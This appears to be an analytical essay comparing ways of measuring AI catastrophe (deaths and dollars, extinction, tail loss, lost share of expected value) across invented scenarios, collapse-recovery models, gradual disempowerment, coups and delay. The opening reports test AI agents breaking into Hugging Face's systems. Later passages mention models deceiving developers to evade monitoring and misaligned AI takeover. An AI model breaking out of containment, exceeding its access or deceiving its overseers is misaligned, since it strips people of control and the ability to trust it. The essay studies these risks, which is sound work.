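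The number of deaths would have been a poor guide in one case already. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in like this is much better evidence of whether people can keep control of AI than a deadlier accident with a badly designed medical chatbot would be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which it runs models, to contain highly capable ones. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the internet and started monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools.

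Companies also look at capabilities that testers can check before release, rather than waiting for deaths. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a capability is a proxy for deaths and damage, which might themselves be a proxy for lost expected value. A company that relied on both proxies would be two steps away from what the expected-value definition measures.

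The state laws also require developers to report some incidents well below the main threshold, including any loss of control that injures even one person. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is defined by the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so deception that endangered only democratic institutions might not qualify.

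Researchers could test the proxy more directly by giving the same experts a set of AI disasters and asking, for each, how many people would die and how likely the world would be to regain its earlier prospects. If the disasters with more deaths were nearly always the ones with a lower chance of recovery, regulators could use the death toll with more confidence. The survey would show only that experts believe the two go together, but we don't yet know whether they do believe that.

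Real incidents would be better evidence. California must publish annual summaries of reported incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. With enough cases, researchers could examine whether the incidents that hurt the most people were also those in which developers came closest to permanently losing control. But the states will anonymise and combine the reports before publishing them, which may make that comparison impossible for anyone outside government.

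## Which AI risks move up or down when the definition changes?

There are not yet enough real incidents to compare, so the next table applies different measures to six invented scenarios to show how much the definition matters. "Chance" means the probability that the scenario happens this century, and each row leaves out the other five dangers.

The pandemic is the earlier one, which kills 50 million people, simplified to have a 1.5% chance of leading to extinction and otherwise do no lasting harm. The AI that takes over creates a future worth a quarter of what people could have expected. The mistreated AI systems have a 20% chance of being welfare subjects, and if they are, their suffering cancels out everything good about the future.

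| Scenario | Chance | Deaths and dollars | Extinction, if it happens | Tail loss, CVaR(5%) | Lost share | What decides its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic, then recovery | 10% | 50 million dead | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% | Whether survivors regain their earlier prospects |
| Cyberattack | 30% | $5 trillion, few dead | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Whether it sets off a wider collapse |
| Takeover by misaligned AI that leaves humans alive | 5% | Few dead, much property seized | 0% | 75% | 75% | How good a future the AI creates |
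| AI-enabled permanent dictatorship | 2% | None | 0% | 27% | 67% | Whether it really is permanent |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 20% | None, and GDP grows | 0% | 40% | 40% | Whether people can reverse it |
| Lasting mistreatment of AI systems | 10% | None | 0% | 40% | 20% | Whether the systems are welfare subjects |

The pandemic and the cyberattack rank highest by deaths and dollars but lowest by lost share. Only the pandemic counts as a catastrophe under an extinction definition. The dictatorship has the second-highest lost share but only the fourth-highest tail loss, because it is the least likely of the six risks and most of the worst 5% of outcomes don't include it. The mistreatment of AI ranks higher by tail loss than by lost share. Its lost share averages a 20% chance of total loss with an 80% chance of no loss, whereas total loss makes up 40% of the worst 5% of outcomes.

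Multiplying each chance by the lost share gives the expected loss. It is largest for the gradual loss of influence, at 8%, followed by the AI takeover at 3.75%, the mistreatment of AI at 2%, the dictatorship at 1.3%, the pandemic at 0.15% and the cyberattack at 0.03%.

Changing one assumption can move a scenario far up or down the ranking. If the AI that takes over creates a future worth 95% of what people expected, the lost share drops from 75% to 5%. If the chance that AI systems are welfare subjects is 1% instead of 20%, their mistreatment ranks below the pandemic. The ranking also depends on whether the mistreatment lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists decisions about the legal rights of digital beings among those that could become locked in once somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If later generations could easily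 repeal a bad law on AI rights, the loss would be limited to the suffering before the repeal.

### Disasters that people survive

The pandemic has a small lost share because we assumed that survivors nearly always regain their earlier prospects. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, calls this sort of assumption recklessly optimistic. The essay defines flourishing as becoming an interstellar species for much of the time until the universe becomes uninhabitable, and measures a catastrophe in "units of extinction":

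cost = (P(flourishing) − P(flourishing given the catastrophe)) ÷ P(flourishing)

This measure is also the lost share, but it assigns zero value to every future in which civilization never reaches the stars. The loss from a catastrophe can exceed one unit if the catastrophe makes the future worse than extinction. Arepo's examples of such a future include planet-wide factory farming and a digital economy driven by fear. The second example is close to the case in the last row of the table.

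To flourish after a collapse, civilisation must first recover, which Arepo defines as regaining just enough technology to destroy itself again. It must then survive long enough to settle other stars. Researchers have written a good deal about the first step but hardly anything about the second. Arepo guesses that people treat our own history as proof that the second step is manageable, although we haven't completed it either.

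The model for the second step is simple. If r is the chance each year that civilisation collapses, and N is the number of years it must spend in danger before it reaches the stars, the chance of getting there without a collapse is

(1 − r)^N

Arepo dates the start of our own dangerous period to 1945, so 80 years of it have passed. If the whole period lasts 155 years and the annual risk is 0.3%, our chance of getting through the remaining 75 years is about 80%.

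The second civilisation would have to start again with fewer resources. We are using up the easily accessible fossil fuels and washing phosphorus into the sea, and much of the metal we have refined might corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. Arepo represents this with a "friction" factor, f, that multiplies the time in danger after each collapse. The kth civilisation's chance of success is then

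(1 − r)^(N × f^(k − 1))

The third column of the next table compares the second civilisation's chance with our own 80%. The last column includes the chance that a third or later civilisation succeeds if the second fails, which raises everybody's prospects. The figures in that column assume that civilisation always recovers.

| Friction | Second civilisation's chance of success | Lost share, comparing only the two chances | Lost share, allowing for later civilisations |
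|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 4 | 16% | 81% | 81% |
| 16 | Less than 0.1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If friction is low, a collapse loses much less expected value once we count later attempts. When friction is high, later attempts add too little to matter, and a collapse is nearly as bad as extinction. Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate friction even to within orders of magnitude, so the model gives us a reason to investigate the question but does little to answer it.

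The chance of recovery also matters. Arepo quotes MacAskill's estimate that it is 95% or more with current natural resources, and below 90% if we have used up the easy-to-reach fossil fuels. If it is 90% after each collapse, the 13% in the table rises to about 25%.

The annual risk is uncertain too. Arepo gets the 0.3% by adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but also tries a figure of 1.6% based on three near misses. These are the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine officer's refusal to agree to a nuclear launch during that crisis, and another officer's decision not to report a false alarm in 1983. Multiplying rough odds for all three, with President Kennedy's estimate of the risk of war used for the missile crisis, gives a 35% chance that we would have avoided nuclear war. That is a risk of 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other dangers.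 This probably counts some of the risk twice, since Kennedy's estimate was for the whole crisis, including the submarine incident.

There might also be too few people for a full recovery. *Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at CEARCH, argues that the values behind today's low birth rates would largely survive a disaster, so the population would probably stabilise far below its present level. A smaller population would take longer to develop technology and have less time to find a way out of permanent decline.

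Michael Dickens, replying to Arepo, agreed that flourishing might be harder after a recovery, but didn't think the model showed that non-extinction catastrophes are about as important as extinction. He asked which assumptions would make them a higher priority than existential risk from AI. Arepo answered with a rough calculation in which a 1% to 2% annual risk of collapse becomes a 20% to 35% risk over the next 10 to 20 years. If a collapse then reduces the chance of flourishing by a tenth, the expected loss is 2% to 3.5%, which is more than the most conservative estimates for AI and much less than the most pessimistic ones.

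The loss from the pandemic in the table depends on how likely it is to bring civilisation down. If the chance is 5%, the lost share rises by 0.7 percentage points with friction at 1.4 and by about 4 points with friction at 4. In both cases, the lost share is still far below the dictatorship's 67%. A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and refined metal for the survivors to use, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them. An AI system that triggered a nuclear launch or shut down the world's communications could therefore do more lasting damage than one that helped to make a virus, even if the virus killed more people.

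The 0.1% figure for the cyberattack comes from the same model. If the attack kills almost nobody but sets the world's progress back by a year, civilisation spends an extra year in danger, which lowers its chance of eventually flourishing by 0.04% to 0.25%, depending on friction.

### A catastrophe without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without a coup, an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't work without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies need people's work, so people have money to spend, and companies have to produce what people want to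 buy.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't. Efforts to protect people's position in one area face pressure from the others, because firms that profit from replacing workers can use the money to change laws and public opinion.

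Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic power shrinks towards zero and most activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. GDP would rise in both cases. Only absolute disempowerment would eventually show up in a count of deaths, and by then people might have no way to reverse it.

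Either outcome can in principle count as a catastrophe under the expected-value definition, but the definition compares the expected value of the future before and after an event, and it isn't obvious which event to use. Chin observes that gradual loss of control has no single defining event, and his model of how it happens uses the displacement of human labour by AI as the event. We could observe that displacement, but it isn't the catastrophe itself, because people who no longer worked could still own companies, vote and live well.

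If we treated each small step as a separate event, none would come near a 50% threshold, even if 50 annual losses of 2% together destroyed most of the future's value.

Another candidate is the moment when the process becomes irreversible. This fits the emphasis on permanence, but people may be unable to identify that moment even afterwards, and most of the expected value could already have been lost by then because people already expected it.

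It seems best to assess the whole process, described by where it ends. Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". We can use today's probabilities to estimate how much lower the future's expected value would be if this were true in 2100. The description also has to include how people got there, because a society that thought carefully before handing power to AI systems it had good reason to trust could have much better prospects than one that drifted into the same position through competition.

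Even for a given event, the size of the loss depends on what AI systems do with the resources they control. Suppose people keep 5% of the world's resources, and value is proportional to the resources that serve worthwhile ends. If AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the other 95%, 95% of the value is lost. If their activities are half as valuable as what people would have done, the loss is about 48%. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this calculation by using Ord's idea of lost potential. They count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose.

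Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and react. He compares this to a bank run, where customers' beliefs can ruin a bank regardless of its finances. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or influence may organise against it long before it does.

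This isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process. They also acknowledge that harm has had a limit, because societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. But they claim that this protection depends on society needing people, and that AI would remove that need. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since a general strike, for example, is a serious threat only while workers are still necessary.

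If Jedlička is right, the lost share should be lower than the 40% in the table. An even chance that people reverse the process would cut it to 20%. But he also expects major social conflict, perhaps provoked by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. A violent struggle over AI could kill many people and still leave humanity with better prospects than a peaceful decline would. The two measures would then rank these outcomes in opposite order.

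### Coups and permanent dictatorships

A coup is easier to identify as an event because it has a date and people responsible for it, but it's hard to know at the time how long the new regime will last.

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues note that even societies that revoked people's rights or committed genocide still relied on human participation, which left people some influence. AI that could fight, administer and produce would let a small group do without most of this cooperation, both when it seized power and for as long as it wanted to keep it.

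The expected-value definition is very sensitive to this change. In the original three-futures example, the future has an expected value of 66 and life under the dictatorship is worth 20. Suppose a coup succeeds, and humanity regains its earlier prospects if the regime later falls.

| Chance that the regime is permanent | Expected value after the coup | Lost share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.7 | 3% |
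| 50% | 43 | 35% |
| 80% | 29.2 | 56% |
| 100% | 20 | 70% |

With a threshold of 50%, the coup becomes an existential catastrophe once the chance of permanence passes about 72%. Two coups could involve the same number of soldiers and deaths, yet only one would be an existential catastrophe because its regime had AI capable of enforcing its rule indefinitely. The two would be equally bad by death count, and neither would qualify under a definition based on extinction.

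The dictator's values matter as much as the regime's durability. If life under a permanent regime were worth 60 instead of 20, the lost share would be only 9%. Someone who cares only about expected value might therefore accept a dictatorship they expected to be benevolent. That seems a good reason to count freedom and self-government, as well as welfare, in the value of a future. It is also very hard to tell beforehand who would be benevolent, since anyone planning a coup has a strong reason to claim they would be.

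*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes some measures that don't require us to predict who the dictator would be or how long the regime would last. One is to distribute power within the institutions likely to govern AGI, so that no single country or company predominates. Another is to require governments to reauthorise major treaties on digital rights and space resources, which would give later generations a chance to undo a mistake.

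### Is delay a loss?

In all six scenarios, something goes wrong. People could also lose value by waiting too long for beneficial AI, and the measures differ even more on that loss.

Suppose AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, as in one of Jones's examples. Delaying it by ten years would then mean about 400 million more deaths, or roughly 5% of the people alive today. If failing to prevent a death counts the same as causing one, the delay is eight times as deadly as the pandemic. Laws based on death counts don't cover these deaths, because nobody could trace them to an incident.

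The same ten-year delay hardly matters against the value of the whole future if all we lose is time. Bostrom's calculation implied that even a century's delay would lose at most a ten-millionth of that value. But Arepo argues that delay might lose far more, because if advanced technology would eventually make civilisation safe, each year of waiting is another year in which something else could destroy it. Faster progress could therefore be worthwhile even if it somewhat raised the risk of catastrophe.

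In Arepo's model, with an annual risk of 0.3%, spending ten more years in danger lowers the chance of flourishing by 0.4% if friction is 1.4, and by 2.4% if it is 4. If AI developers used those ten years to reduce the chance that AI destroys the future by one percentage point, the delay would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. So the argument for speed depends on how dangerous the world is without AI, how badly civilisation would cope after a collapse, and whether good AI would end the other dangers. Arepo admits that a world with benign AI might be more like business as usual at a faster pace, with many of the same risks, in which case hurrying wouldn't make us safe.

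We also have good reasons not to call delay a catastrophe. Greaves's preferred definition requires a loss to be permanent, and once the AI arrives, the future from that date on may be as good as it would have been without the delay. Delay is also a loss only relative to some earlier arrival date. If we choose the earliest date that anyone could have achieved, then any time spent on safety tests or sleep counts as a loss of value.

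The extra time might also make the future better. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists changing when AGI arrives, for example through international limits on computing power, as one way to improve what people lock in. A delay would give them longer to think about values and institutions before anyone makes an irreversible decision. But those who die during the delay lose everything they had, and a fair comparison has to include them. It seems better to include delay in the calculation, without assuming that its net effect is good or bad, than to add it to a list of catastrophes.

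### Where extra effort does the most good

Even with a perfect ranking by expected loss, we wouldn't know what to work on first. In the table, the expected loss from the AI takeover is 25 times that from the pandemic. But suppose another $1 billion would remove either a tenth of the pandemic risk or only a thousandth of the takeover risk. Spending it on the pandemic risk would save 0.015% of the future's value, while spending it on the takeover risk would save 0.00375%, so reducing the pandemic risk would be four times as good a use of the money.

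Wei Dai was worried about several dangers that might remain even if AI systems try to do what their users want, such as AI so persuasive that it corrupts people's values. In an online exchange, he asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah whether such problems would cause a smaller loss of expected value than a failure of alignment. Shah replied that he was comparing the value of additional work on each problem, and that he disliked talking about "expected value lost" because it isn't always clear what to count. He argued that people will almost inevitably have different goals, so the future won't be exactly what any of them wanted, and he found it odd to call the difference a loss if there is no way to regain it.

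When Dai asked for numbers, Shah offered some that he called very fake. He guessed that alignment was 100 times as likely as persuasion to be an existential problem, and that alignment work done now was ten times as likely to address the right problem but also ten times as hard to produce. The last two figures cancel out, so alignment work comes out about 100 times as valuable as work on persuasion. Dai put the first ratio at between 1 and 5, which, with Shah's other guesses unchanged, makes alignment work only one to five times as valuable. Shah had said in advance that if the numbers favoured persuasion, he would distrust them before he changed his mind, so they can't have been the real basis of his view.

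His definition of the risk from a single problem is more useful. It counts only the cases in which an existential catastrophe happens and solving that problem, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented it. Suppose a society cooperates so badly that persuasive AI and a reckless arms race would each have ruined its future. Solving only one of these problems would not have saved that future. If we assigned the full loss to each, we would count the same future twice and overestimate what work on either could achieve.

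The value of extra work also changes as people do more of it. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism shows only that putting more resources into a small set of risks is very valuable now. It doesn't show that this would still be true after substantial investment, or that the far future should decide most of our other choices. Dickens made a related point in his reply to Arepo. People who are 90% confident that one problem matters more than another may neglect the second so completely that it becomes the better use of the next dollar.

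Some research groups use lost value to set their priorities, though in different ways. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, judges actions by how much they raise expected value, so it recommends work on possible lock-ins alongside work on existential risk. This is the right kind of comparison, but the article doesn't estimate how much any of its proposals would achieve.

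Kulveit and colleagues begin from an "irrecoverable loss of potential" but don't calculate an expected loss. They call for research on how to measure disempowerment and protect human influence, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That could mean that further effort would achieve very little, or that the first few researchers to look for a plan would achieve a great deal.
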